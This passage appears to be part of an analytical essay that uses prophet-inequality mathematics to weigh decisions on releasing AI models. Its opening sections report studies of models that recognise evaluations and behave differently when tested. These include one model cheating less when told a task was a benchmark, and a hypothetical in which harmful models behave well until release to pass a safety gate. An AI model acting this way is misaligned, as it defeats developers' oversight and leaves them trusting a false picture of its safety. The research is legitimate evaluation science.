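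Among kinds of banned content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92 percent of the time. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, was right 54 percent of the time, not much better than chance. Across three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

But much of that correlation presumably arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, assuming no change from the previous model's rates was about as accurate overall as the simulation. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had really changed, and such changes matter most at a gate.

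The largest error was for "calculator hacking", where a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments. They estimate that the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 without those differences, so better engineering could probably remove much of the error.

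Research like this shows how results before release correspond to what happens afterwards, which the noise theorem assumes is known. It covers only part of the payoff, because the graders count misbehaviour but don't measure the harm it causes or the good the model does otherwise.

Rare disasters are a harder problem. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The simulation would miss it about 90 percent of the time. If the harm of 10,000 in our earlier example came from a failure like this, halting every model that showed it in the simulation would raise the developer's average payoff from 0 to about 8.5. The prophet earns 99.

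### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts, it labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of those from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4 percent of those from real use. The rate for simulated conversations was close to the rate for real ones, which is another reason to use simulation.

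Many models can tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts into the two categories. Each model's score was how often it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. The benchmark measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or act on it.

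Some evaluators already treat evaluation awareness as a serious problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results were unreliable. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

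The evidence on how knowing about a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment that gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding a line saying the task was part of a benchmark reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent. The same line made almost no difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, with rates of 57 and 53 percent. The experiment was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But a model that cheats less when it knows about the test will look safer at the gate than it is.

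*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. It compared how AI agents at OpenAI responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in comparable real situations, and all six models did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose improved its results substantially, and giving it a false purpose made them worse.

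So what a model thinks the test is measuring seems to matter more than whether it recognises a test. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* similarly reports that, on a safety dataset, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with a request when it reasoned that the user was testing its abilities than when it reasoned that they were testing its limits.

Anthropic hasn't published the size of the effect for its latest models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company's own analysis of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal states linked recognizing a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, up from 36 percent or less for three earlier models. But cheema finds almost nothing in the published results about whether those choices made the model look better or worse.

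The noise theorem still holds when tests and real use differ, as long as the developer knows how large the gap is. If every model did worse in tests by the same amount, the developer would correct for it when calculating *W*. But the gap differs in direction between studies and, if peralice is right, can change from one model to the next, so that a correction based on Fable 5.1 would have been wrong for Fable 5.2.

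Misjudging the test's error rates can be worse than having no test. Suppose the earlier candidate, with its 1 percent chance of being harmful, would now do 20,000 of harm. The developer believes its test misses 10 percent of harmful models and wrongly fails 5 percent of good ones, so it expects to average 74 by releasing whatever passes. But if half of the harmful models recognise the test and behave well until release, the test misses 55 percent of them. The developer then loses 16 on average, when it could have halted everything and lost nothing.

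## Are successive results independent?

Even a developer with perfect tests can't rely on the half guarantee unless its candidates are independent, meaning that the result for one doesn't change what the developer expects from the next. Successive models from one company usually share data, code and staff, and the company may build each model from the last, so their payoffs are probably related.

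Some kinds of dependence leave the guarantee intact, while others reduce it to almost nothing.

### Where the proof uses independence

The threshold proof needs independence only for the bonus, the part of the developer's earnings above the threshold *T*. It calculates the average bonus from candidate *i* as

P(free at *i*) × E[(*V*ᵢ − *T*)⁺].

This multiplication assumes that candidate *i* is as good on average when the developer is still free as it is overall. If poor early candidates are a sign of poor later ones, the developer will mostly be free when there is nothing worth shipping. The opposite pattern would do no harm, because the proof only requires that later candidates be no worse on average after the developer has rejected the earlier ones than they are overall.

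The running example shows both directions. We change only whether candidate 3's success depends on candidate 2's, and keep every candidate's payoffs and overall chance of success the same.

| Candidate 3 can succeed | Best rule | Prophet | Developer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only if candidate 2 fails | 90 | 102 | 88% |
| Regardless of candidate 2 | 70 | 96 | 73% |
| Only if candidate 2 succeeds | 50 | 90 | 56% |

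In the last row, a developer whose second candidate fails gains nothing by waiting for the third. If the second candidate succeeds, the third is worth 80 on average, so the developer takes the 100. It therefore never ships the 200, which the prophet ships one time in five.

### A line of candidates that can fail

The share is still above half in all three rows, but it can be much lower in a longer sequence. Suppose the first of five candidates is worth 1, and each later candidate has a 1/10 probability of being worth ten times the one before it. Otherwise, that candidate and all later ones are worthless.

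Waiting neither helps nor hurts on average, because a developer holding a candidate worth 100 can either ship it or take a one in ten chance of 1,000, which is also worth 100 on average. Every stopping rule therefore averages 1, as long as it doesn't refuse the last candidate. The prophet instead ships the last candidate before the line fails.

| Last good candidate | Probability | Prophet's payoff | Contribution to the average |
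|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 9% | 10 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9% | 100 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.09% | 1,000 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.01% | 10,000 | 1 |

The prophet averages 4.6, so the developer gets about 22 percent.

The usual threshold is half of the prophet's average, or 2.3, so the developer ships candidate 2 if it is worth 10. The developer can still choose candidate 3 in 90 percent of cases, and by the proof's reasoning the average bonus there would be about 0.88. The actual bonus is zero because candidate 3 is worth 100 only if candidate 2 was worth 10, and in that case the developer has already stopped.

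With *n* candidates whose payoffs grow by a factor of *r* with probability 1/*r* at each step, the prophet averages *n* − (*n* − 1)/*r* while the developer still averages 1. As *r* increases, the developer's share falls towards 1/*n*. It can't fall below 1/*n*, because the developer can always ship the candidate with the highest average payoff, and this holds even when results aren't independent. Bayrak and colleagues prove the same lower bound for a more general problem, in which the decider can accept a fraction of each offer.

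With only two candidates, 1/*n* is one half, so dependence can't weaken the guarantee at all. It starts to matter with the third.

This can happen even when the decider knows the payoffs in advance. *Prophet Inequalities with Delayed and Uncertain Acceptance* (2026) uses the same growing sequence of values, but the decider doesn't know whether an offer will go through if chosen. When those outcomes are correlated, the guaranteed share again shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. A developer could face something similar if it knew what each model was worth but not whether the launch would succeed.

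A one in ten chance of survival is extreme, and Allaart (2004), in *Prophet regions ... with random discounting*, covers the milder cases. The candidates' own payoffs are independent, but at each step chance multiplies everything still to come by a number between 0 and 1. The worst case is a line that either survives a step intact or fails completely. If it survives each step with probability β, the prophet averages less than

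(1 − β)*n* + 2β

times as much as the best rule, and no tighter limit is possible. Setting β to 1 gives the classic factor of two, and as β falls towards zero the factor approaches *n*. Here is the share that the developer can count on.

| Chance of surviving each step | 5 candidates | 10 candidates | 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 43% | 36% | 15% |
| 50% | 29% | 17% | 4% |
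| 10% | 21% | 11% | 2% |

This is fairly encouraging for a developer with a few candidates. If each step has a 10 percent chance of ending the line, the guarantee with five candidates falls only from 50 to 43 percent. But the guarantee holds only if the candidates have nothing else in common.

A developer could also try to make up for dependence by running several unrelated lines. Ezra and Garbuz (2024), in *The Competition Complexity of Prophet Inequalities with Correlations*, ask how many independent repeats of a whole sequence a decider needs to get close to what a prophet earns from one. The number doesn't depend on the sequence's length if the offers are independent, but it grows in proportion to the length if they are dependent. In the tenfold example, each line adds at most 1 to the developer's average, so the developer would have to train at least five lines of frontier models, and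 ship only one model, to reach 90 percent of the prophet's 4.6.

### A hidden factor that all candidates share

In the tenfold example, the developer always knows whether the line has failed. *Threshold Dynamics and Correlated Prophet Inequalities* (Correa, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) studies a milder problem in which each payoff combines a part specific to the candidate with a part shared by all candidates. The decider knows the probability distribution of each part but sees only the combined payoff.

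Suppose first that the shared factor, which is equally likely to be 0 or 100, adds to each payoff. Candidate 1's own part is also equally likely to be 0 or 100, and candidate 2's own part is always 60. If candidate 1 is worth 100, the developer can't tell whether the candidate is good or the shared factor is high. Candidate 2 will be worth 60 in the first case and 160 in the second. That averages 110, so the developer should wait, although it will regret waiting half the time.

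The best rule averages 120 here. A developer that knew the shared factor would average 130, the same as the prophet, so not knowing it lowers the average by 10 units.

In general, Correa and colleagues show that the developer can secure 0.41 of the prophet's average with a single threshold, if it always takes the last candidate when nothing earlier has reached the threshold. Taking the last candidate helps because it is worth at least the shared amount. A simpler version guarantees 0.4 by setting the threshold at *M*, the average value of the best own part, with probability 20 percent and at half of *M* otherwise. Raising the lower threshold by about 3 percent, in cases where that helps, increases the guarantee to 0.41.

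No single-threshold rule can guarantee 0.475, so even this simple dependence rules out the classic guarantee of one half for such rules. Correa and colleagues leave open whether another kind of rule could achieve one half. A more flexible rule could use what earlier candidates reveal about the shared factor, but by the time they have revealed much, few candidates remain.

If the shared factor multiplies each payoff instead, the guarantee collapses. No rule can promise appreciably more than the 1/*n* floor.

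The proof relies on two tricks. First, the shared factor can vary over such an enormous range that the developer learns almost nothing about a candidate from the size of its payoff, and can usefully observe only how the candidates compare with each other. Second, the candidates' own parts follow a pattern that makes these comparisons useless too. Each candidate has the same small chance of being exceptional, and nearly all of the prophet's average comes from exceptional candidates. But the ordinary ones also tend to improve enormously at each step, so an exceptional candidate looks like one more ordinary improvement. The developer can infer that a candidate was almost certainly exceptional only when the next one is worse. By then it has shelved the exceptional candidate and, without recall, cannot return to it.

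Correa and colleagues don't discuss AI models, so any parallel is a guess. A shared amount added to each payoff could be the benefit of having any up-to-date model on the market, which the developer gets whichever candidate it ships. A shared multiplier could be how many people will use the company's models, or how much they will rely on them. The multiplier seems more realistic, since most of a release's value probably scales with use. The range needed for a complete collapse is far less realistic, because a company usually has some idea of how many users to expect.

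The developer can also try to learn the shared factor. Once it does, the remaining uncertainty about each candidate is independent of the others, and the half guarantee applies again. A company unsure about demand might gain more from a market survey than from a better stopping rule. This wouldn't work in the tenfold example, where the only unknown is when the line will fail, because a developer who knew that would know every result in advance, as the prophet does.

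### Milder kinds of dependence

Dependence can also help. Rinott and Samuel-Cahn (1987), in *Comparisons of Optimal Stopping Values and Prophet Inequalities*, consider offers with a weak form of negative dependence, meaning that if every earlier offer fell below some level, the next one is no more likely than usual to be low. The threshold proof needs just this condition, so a threshold rule still achieves the half guarantee. They also show that the best rule earns at least as much as it would from independent offers with the same individual distributions. That is why it earned 90 rather than 70 when candidate 3 could succeed only if candidate 2 failed.

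Successive models might be negatively dependent if a failed evaluation leads the developer to fix the problem, making the next candidate better than it would otherwise have been. They might equally be positively dependent if the developer doesn't know how to fix the cause of the failure.

Another intermediate case is pairwise independence, where any two offers are independent but three or more may not be. For example, in two fair coin tosses, the events "the first is heads", "the second is heads" and "the two match" are pairwise independent, but knowing any two settles the third. Caragiannis, Gravin and colleagues (2021) prove a guarantee of about 0.414 for pairwise independent offers in *Relaxing the Independence Assumption in Sequential Posted Pricing*. It is hard to see why models would be related in this way, but the result is useful as a building block.

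*Prophet Inequalities with Linear Correlations and Augmentations* (Immorlica, Singla and Waggoner, 2020) treats each payoff as a weighted sum of hidden features. The decider knows the weights but sees only the total. The paper's examples are houses and job applicants, who may share a university or a previous employer. For AI models, the features could be datasets or training methods.

The guarantee then shrinks in proportion to the smaller of two numbers: the most features that any one candidate has, and the most candidates that share any one feature. No rule can improve on this by more than a constant factor. So a developer with many candidates keeps a useful guarantee if each training method appears in only a few of them. The constants are poor, though. When a shared amount is added to every payoff, the general bound is about 1.2 percent of the prophet's average. Correa and colleagues note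 that this can be improved to 12.5 percent, then raise it to 41 percent with their own method.

### When a single threshold stops working

A single threshold can fail badly even when another simple rule does well. Ezra and Garbuz give a case with two offers. The first can take a very wide range of values, and the second is always, say, a thousand times as large as the first. The decider should wait for the second. But if a decider with a fixed threshold accepts either offer, it will nearly always accept the first, because it accepts the second only when the first is below the threshold by no more than a factor of a thousand.

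Immorlica and colleagues show that this can happen when each candidate shares something only with its neighbours. In one version of their example, each candidate's payoff is its own part plus 1 percent of the next candidate's own part. Candidate 1's own part is worth 100 with probability 1 in 100, candidate 2's is worth 10,000 with probability 1 in 10,000, and so on. So if candidate 2's own part is worth 10,000, candidate 1 is worth at least 100.

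With a threshold of 100, the developer stops at candidate 1 and misses the 10,000. If candidate 3 will be worth a million, the developer stops at candidate 2 with 10,000. Higher thresholds cause the same problem at later candidates. With any fixed threshold, the developer earns little more than 1 on average, while the prophet earns nearly *n*.

The developer can avoid this by deciding in advance to ignore every second candidate. The remaining candidates have no parts in common, so they are independent, and a threshold secures half of their best value. Either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered candidates account for at least half of the prophet's average, so the developer can guarantee a quarter of that average by considering only the better group. For a long sequence, this is much better than 1/*n*, even though the developer ignores some good candidates.

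Correa and colleagues extend this idea to arbitrary dependence, provided that each candidate depends on at most *d* others. The developer sorts the candidates into at most *d* + 1 groups so that no two in the same group depend on each other, picks a group at random and ignores the rest. Any two candidates in the chosen group are independent, so a rule for pairwise independence works there. This guarantees

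1/(3(*d* + 1))

of the prophet's average. With *d* equal to 2, that is one ninth, which beats the 1/*n* floor only if there are more than nine candidates. It probably won't help with successive generations of a model, because a flaw in the first can carry through to all the others.

The choice of threshold also matters more when payoffs aren't quite independent. Immorlica and colleagues find that half the average value of the best offer is still a safe threshold if something unexpectedly raises the offers, but the median value of the best offer isn't. Suppose each of ten candidates is worth 100 with probability 1/100 and otherwise nothing. The best one is usually worth nothing, so the median is zero. A developer that accepts anything above zero averages 9.6, the same as the prophet. But if the first candidate gains a bonus of 0.01, the developer always takes it and averages about 1. With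 a threshold of half the average, or 4.8, the developer rejects a first candidate worth only 0.01 and still averages 9.6.

That threshold still guarantees half of the original best value even if an adversary chooses the bonuses after seeing the earlier offers. This is a good reason to prefer half the average to the median, but it only partly addresses dependence because the guarantee doesn't count the bonuses.

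### The loss in units of payoff

The difference bound holds up much better than the ratio. Hill and Kertz (1983), in *Stop rule inequalities for uniformly bounded sequences of random variables*, worked out how much a prophet can gain when payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and depend on each other in any way at all. If there are *n* + 1 candidates and the best rule averages *x*, the prophet averages at most

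*x*(1 + *n*(1 − *x*^(1/*n*))).

Dividing every payoff in the tenfold example by 10,000 makes *x* equal to 0.0001. With *n* equal to 4, the limit is 4.6 times *x*, which is exactly what the prophet gets. So with five candidates and a best rule whose average is this small relative to the largest possible payoff, no other example gives the prophet a larger advantage.

With no limit on the number of candidates, Hill and Kertz show that the prophet's average stays below *x* − *x* ln *x*, where ln is the natural logarithm. The loss is therefore less than −*x* ln *x*. This bound is largest when *x* is 1/e, where it also equals 1/e, or about 0.37. For independent payoffs, they had found a bound of one quarter.

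| Best rule's average | Prophet's, at most, if independent | Prophet's, at most, if dependent | Share, if dependent | Loss, if dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0010 | 10% | 0.0009 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.056 | 18% | 0.046 |
| 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 50% | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 90% | 0.09 |

The share can be very low while the loss stays capped because a very low share requires payoffs that are both rare and enormous, and those payoffs widen the range against which we measure the loss. In the tenfold example, payoffs run up to 10,000, so the cap for five candidates is about 3,277, which is too large to reassure anyone who normally expects to earn 1. The developer loses 3.6 units, more than three quarters of what it could have had with foresight.

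The developer's loss comes closest to the cap when growth is much less dramatic. Suppose five successive candidates would be worth 41, 51, 64, 80 and 100, but each step from one to the next has a one in five chance of ending the line. Every rule averages 41, because the growth only just makes up for the risk. The prophet averages 74. The developer gets 56 percent of that, but the loss of 33 units is a third of the largest payoff. Steady improvement with a modest risk of failure is also far more plausible for an AI company than tenfold jumps.

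Even slight dependence can raise the cap. By Allaart's result, with no limit on the number of steps, the cap rises from 0.25 with no chance of failure to about 0.366, almost 1/e, with a 1 percent chance of failure at each step. The change is smaller for a short sequence. With three candidates, the cap for any kind of dependence is about 0.30, so a developer whose payoffs lie between 0 and 200 could lose at most about 59 units, compared with 50 if the payoffs were independent.

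### What correlated scores can show

The deployment simulations by Williams and colleagues give some evidence that successive models' results are dependent. The previous model's rates of misbehaviour predicted GPT-5.4's about as well overall as the simulation did, so a developer that has seen one model already knows a good deal about the next. But this evidence concerns rates of misbehaviour rather than payoffs.

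Correlations between benchmark scores are harder to interpret. If scores on two benchmarks each rise by about ten points with every generation, they will be almost perfectly correlated across five generations, even if the surprises in individual scores are unrelated. The theorem still holds when later candidates are better than earlier ones, as long as the developer could have forecast the improvement at the start. Results are dependent when a surprise in one candidate changes the forecast for the next.

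It also matters whether the correlation is between tests or between candidates. Pollanen's calculations concern different tests that miss the same flaws in one candidate. This overlap affects how much we can learn about that candidate from a set of tests, but it doesn't show whether the next candidate will have the same flaws.

Scores can also move together because the tests share an error. Take the earlier example with the shared 0 or 100, but suppose the shared amount is now a test error that raises the scores and not the payoffs. The two candidates' scores have a correlation of 0.71, while their payoffs are independent. The developer still does worse than the noise-limited prophet, averaging 70 against 80, because it can't tell from the first score alone whether the candidate is good or the error raised its score. The prophet sees both scores in advance and can work out the error. The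 earlier result about noisy tests doesn't apply here, because it assumed that one candidate's score gives no information about another's payoff.

Test scores can also fail to show that models are dependent. If every model in a series gets full marks on a safety test, the scores don't vary, so they can't be correlated with anything. But the models could still share a serious flaw that the test doesn't detect, and releasing any of them would then cause the same harm.

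We couldn't work out how much of the guarantee survives from the correlation between payoffs, even if we measured it perfectly. In the tenfold example, the correlation between candidates 2 and 3 is only 0.30. If the jumps are a hundredfold, it falls to 0.10, yet the developer's share of the prophet's average also drops, from 22 to 20 percent. If we instead add the same random amount, equally likely to be 0 or 1,000, to every payoff in the running example, the correlation between candidates 2 and 3 is 0.98. But the developer earns 96 percent of the prophet's average, because it gets the added amount whichever candidate it ships.

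To test the assumption directly, a developer could record a forecast of every planned candidate's payoff before evaluating the first, then check whether candidates that followed a rejection tended to fall short of their forecasts. That pattern breaks the proof. The developer would need many rejections to distinguish it from bad luck, and most developers have rejected very few finished models.

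## Are the distributions known in advance?

The half guarantee holds for every set of independent, non-negative offers, but the developer has to calculate its threshold from the distributions of its candidates' payoffs. The usual threshold, half of the prophet's average payoff, is 48 in the running example. A developer that overestimated every payoff tenfold would set it at 480, reject all three candidates and end with nothing. One that underestimated every payoff tenfold would set it at 4.8 and ship candidate 1 for a payoff of 40.

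A developer can misjudge the prophet's average payoff, *M*, and still have a guarantee. The threshold proof shows that a decider with any threshold *T* up to *M* earns, on average, at least the smaller of *T* and *M* − *T*. If the developer sets *T* at half its estimate of *M*, an estimate 20 percent too high or too low still guarantees 40 percent of *M*. The guarantee falls to 25 percent if the estimate is half the true figure and disappears if it is double, so it is safer to guess low than high.

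Suppose the developer knows only that *M* lies somewhere between *L* and *U*. Its safest threshold is *LU*/(*L* + *U*), which guarantees a share of

*L*/(*L* + *U*).

With a range of 50 to 100, the threshold is 33 and the guarantee is one third. But a developer that knows nothing and picks one of its *n* candidates at random already gets 1/*n* of the prophet's average. The threshold therefore guarantees more than a random pick only if *U* is less than twice *L* with three candidates, or less than four times *L* with five.

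### One past draw per candidate

*Prophet Inequalities with Limited Information* (Azar, Kleinberg and Weinberg, 2013) calls knowledge of the distributions a very strong assumption and replaces it with samples. A sample is one past draw from the same distribution as the offer. For a bicycle seller, it could be what a similar buyer offered last month.

The simplest rule needs one sample from each offer's distribution. The decider accepts the first offer that exceeds the largest sample. Researchers had long known that this earns at least a quarter of the prophet's average. Wang (2018), in *The Prophet Inequality Can Be Solved Optimally with a Single Set of Samples*, proved that it earns at least half, and Rubinstein, Wang and Weinberg (2019), in *Optimal Single-Choice Prophet Inequalities from Samples*, gave a version of the same proof. One sample from each distribution therefore gives as good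 a guarantee as knowing the distributions fully.

To see why, suppose we draw two values for each candidate and toss a fair coin to decide which is the sample and which is the real payoff. This doesn't change the probabilities, because both values come from the same distribution. We can then hold the values fixed and average over the coin tosses alone. We assume the values are continuous, so there are no ties.

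Suppose the two draws for candidate 1 are 90 and 30, and the two for candidate 2 are 70 and 50. The coins can land in four equally likely ways.

| Real payoffs | Samples | Prophet gets | Rule gets, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 70 | 30 and 50 | 90 | 70 |
| 90 and 50 | 30 and 70 | 90 | 90 |
| 30 and 70 | 90 and 50 | 70 | 0 |
| 30 and 50 | 90 and 70 | 50 | 0 |

The prophet averages 75 and the rule at least 40. In the first row, both payoffs exceed the threshold of 50, so the rule does worst when the smaller one comes first.

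In the general proof, *W*₁, *W*₂ and so on are all the draws, listed from largest to smallest. *W*ₖ is the first value in the list whose partner has already appeared, which is the 50 in the example. The values above *W*ₖ all belong to different candidates, so their coin tosses are independent.

The prophet gets *W*₁ if it is a real payoff, which has probability ½. If *W*₁ is a sample and *W*₂ is real, the prophet gets *W*₂, with probability ¼, and so on down the list. If all the values above *W*ₖ are samples, *W*ₖ must be real, because its partner is one of them. The prophet's average is therefore

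*W*₁/2 + *W*₂/4 + … + *W*ₖ₋₁/2ᵏ⁻¹ + *W*ₖ/2ᵏ⁻¹.

The rule gets nothing if *W*₁ is a sample, because no payoff exceeds it. If *W*₁ is real and *W*₂ is a sample, the rule gets *W*₁, with probability ¼. If the first two are real and *W*₃ is a sample, it gets at least *W*₂, with probability ⅛. If all the values above *W*ₖ are real, *W*ₖ is a sample and the rule gets at least *W*ₖ₋₁. Its average is at least

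*W*₁/4 + *W*₂/8 + … + *W*ₖ₋₂/2ᵏ⁻¹ + *W*ₖ₋₁/2ᵏ⁻¹.

Half of the prophet's average has the same terms up to *W*ₖ₋₂, followed by *W*ₖ₋₁/2ᵏ + *W*ₖ/2ᵏ. The rule's last term is at least as large as these two together, because *W*ₖ₋₁ is larger than *W*ₖ. So the rule's average is at least half the prophet's, whatever the draws.

The proof assumes the rule always receives the smallest payoff above the threshold, so the guarantee holds even if an adversary sees every value before choosing the order of arrival.

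If values can tie, the decider attaches a random number to each and uses it to break the tie. With that addition, the rule averages 48 in the running example, exactly half of the prophet's 96. A developer that knew the whole table could average 70, so knowing the distributions still helps, even though it doesn't improve the worst-case guarantee.

Adjusting this threshold for safety is a bad idea, because Wang shows that multiplying the largest sample by any fixed number other than one destroys the guarantee. If the developer raises the threshold, it will never ship a candidate that always has the same payoff. Lowering the threshold can also fail. Suppose candidate 1 is always worth 1, and candidate 2 is worth a million with probability 1/100 and otherwise nothing. The largest sample is usually 1, so a developer that lowers the threshold by a tenth, to 0.9, usually ships candidate 1 and earns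 on average only about 1 percent of what the prophet does. Under the original rule, the developer breaks the tie at random, skips candidate 1 about half the time, and earns half of the prophet's average.

### From no knowledge to full knowledge

If the developer has no samples and the offers can have any distributions and come in any order, it can't do better than the 1/*n* it would get by picking at random.

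A stopping rule can do better if the offers all have the same distribution, even an unknown one. It passes over the first 1/e of them, or about 37 percent, and then accepts the first that beats everything so far. This is the standard solution to the secretary problem, in which someone sees candidates in random order and tries to pick the best. The rule finds the best offer at least 1/e of the time, so it earns at least 1/e of the prophet's average.

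Correa, Dütting and colleagues (2018) prove in *Prophet Inequalities for Independent Random Variables from an Unknown Distribution* that no rule can guarantee more. This is surprising, since the decider could learn about later offers from earlier ones. But for any rule, an adversary can find a large set of values on which the rule practically ignores an offer's size and responds only to whether it is the best so far. The adversary then draws the offers from that set and makes one rare value so large that the expected payoff depends almost entirely on accepting it. The decider therefore has to find the best offer using ranks alone, as in the secretary problem.

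The limit is still 1/e if the number of samples grows more slowly than the number of offers. But Correa and colleagues give a rule that guarantees about 63 percent with *n* − 1 samples for *n* offers. The decider accepts the first offer if it beats all the samples. If not, the decider adds it to the samples, removes one value at random, and uses the largest remaining value as the threshold for the next offer.

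With ten offers, each has a one in ten chance of beating the other nine values. An offer that does so is the best of ten draws, so on average it is worth what the prophet gets. The decider accepts an offer with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent, and so earns that share of the prophet's average. As the number of offers grows, this share falls towards 63 percent.

Here are the guarantees for the two most relevant cases, including some later improvements that Feng and colleagues list.

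| What the decider knows | Different distributions, fixed order | Identical distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Only the number of offers | 1/*n* | 0.368 |
| One sample per offer | 0.5 | 0.671 |
| A larger fixed number of samples per offer | 0.5 | close to 0.745 |
| The prophet's average payoff | 0.5 | 0.742 |
| Every distribution | 0.5 | 0.745 |

Rubinstein and colleagues proved that, for any desired closeness to 0.745, a fixed number of samples per offer is enough, however many offers there are. Cristi and Ziliotto (2023), in *Prophet Inequalities Require Only a Constant Number of Samples*, extended this to offers with different distributions that arrive in random order or in an order the decider chooses. Getting within ε of the best possible guarantee takes at most on the order of 1/ε⁵ samples per offer.

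Cristi and Ziliotto's result holds even when the samples miss the most important payoffs. They prove that the decider doesn't need to know the upper tails of the distributions, meaning how likely the very largest payoffs are and how large they might be. In an example they give, one offer has a modest, certain value, and each of the others has a tiny chance of being worth some huge, unknown amount. The samples from the others will almost certainly all be zero, but the decider can still guarantee as large a share as if it knew the amount. This helps a developer that can't say how valuable its best possible model would be.

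If the decider knows the general shape of the distribution and lacks only a number such as its average, it may not need past samples. *Asymptotically Optimal Learning for Parametric Prophet Inequalities* (2026) gives a rule that estimates the missing number from the first offers, then uses a cautious version of that estimate to set its thresholds. As the number of offers grows, the rule's performance approaches that of a rule with full information. A developer with three candidates can't use this method, because it would have to give up one or two of them to estimate the number.

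### Forecasts that may be wrong

A developer is more likely to have a forecast of its candidates' distributions than samples from them. Small errors in the forecast reduce the expected payoff only slightly if payoffs are limited. *On the Robustness of Mechanism Design under Total Variation Distance* (2023) measures the error as the largest difference between an event's forecast and true probabilities. If that difference is at most ε for each of *n* candidates and payoffs lie between 0 and *b*, the expected payoff from a fixed threshold is at most *n*ε*b* below the developer's forecast.

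In the running example, suppose candidates 2 and 3 are each five percentage points less likely to succeed than forecast. The bound limits the developer's loss to 2 × 0.05 × 200 = 20 of the 70 it expects, but it actually loses 8.5.

This bound becomes useless when there are many candidates and most of the value comes from rare successes. *Prophet and Secretary at the Same Time* (Kehne and Kesselheim, 2025) shows how badly a nearly correct forecast can fail. Suppose 10,000 identical offers are each forecast to be worth zero, but each has a 1 percent chance of being worth something. The forecast is correct for 99 percent of the offers but doesn't help in choosing among the rest. In cases like this, no rule can guarantee much more than the 1/e available without a forecast.

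Two papers from November 2025 look for rules that do well when the forecast is correct and still guarantee something when it is wrong. Both assume that all offers are drawn from the same distribution. *Optimal Stopping with a Predicted Prior* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains why the best known rules don't do both. If the forecast puts payoffs between 2 and 3 but they actually lie between 0 and 1, a rule that relies on it rejects every offer. If the forecast is far too low, the rule accepts the first offer.

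The two papers independently give similar three-phase rules. The decider first rejects every offer, to learn what offers look like. In the second phase, the decider accepts an offer that is the best so far and also exceeds a threshold based on the forecast. In the last phase, the decider ignores the forecast and accepts any offer that is the best so far. If the forecast is much too low, the middle phase works like the last, and if it is much too high, the middle phase works like the first. In both cases, the decider follows the secretary rule with a slightly wrong starting point, which still earns a reasonable share.

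Kehne and Kesselheim's formula gives the following guarantees for long sequences. The last column shows what the decider would get by choosing at random between the best rule for a known distribution and the secretary rule.

| Share if the forecast is wrong | Share if it is right | Share if it is right, choosing between rules at random |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 66% | 54% |
| 33% | 55% | 40% |
| 37% | 37% | 37% |

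In the middle row, the decider rejects the first 22 percent of offers, then relies on the forecast until 54 percent have passed. Bai and colleagues improve the trade-off further by lowering the threshold gradually during the middle phase.

Kehne and Kesselheim also prove that no rule can guarantee both 0.745 with a correct forecast and 1/e with a wrong one. To get 0.745 in the hardest case, a decider must usually accept a high offer that comes early. An adversary can then make such offers common and add a few far better ones later. The first high offer looks the same in both situations, so even a decider that learns as it goes can't tell them apart in time. The loss they prove is tiny, though, so there may still be much better compromises. Bai and colleagues prove a similar conflict for a decider that tries to maximize its chance of picking the best offer. The best guarantee for that goal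 is 58 percent with a known distribution and 37 percent without one, and no rule achieves both.

Successive AI models don't have identical payoff distributions, which makes a wrong forecast much more harmful. Kehne and Kesselheim point out that when distributions differ and the order is fixed, no rule can guarantee appreciably more than 1/*n* if its forecast is wrong. The true payoffs could then follow any sequence, including the series of tenfold improvements that can end at any step.

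A developer who knows the distributions might do better by also forecasting the best payoff that is actually coming. *Prophet Inequality with Conservative Prediction* shows that this helps if the forecast is never too high. For example, a forecast that always lies between 80 and 100 percent of the best payoff raises the guarantee from 50 to 83 percent. A developer who doesn't know how close the forecast is can keep the 50 percent guarantee and still get 75 percent when the forecast is exactly right.

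But if the forecast can be too high by any amount, the share of the prophet's average that a rule guarantees when the forecast is right and the share it guarantees when the forecast is wrong can't add up to more than 100 percent. A rule that guarantees 90 percent when the forecast is right can guarantee at most 10 percent when it is wrong.

### Why the last model isn't a sample

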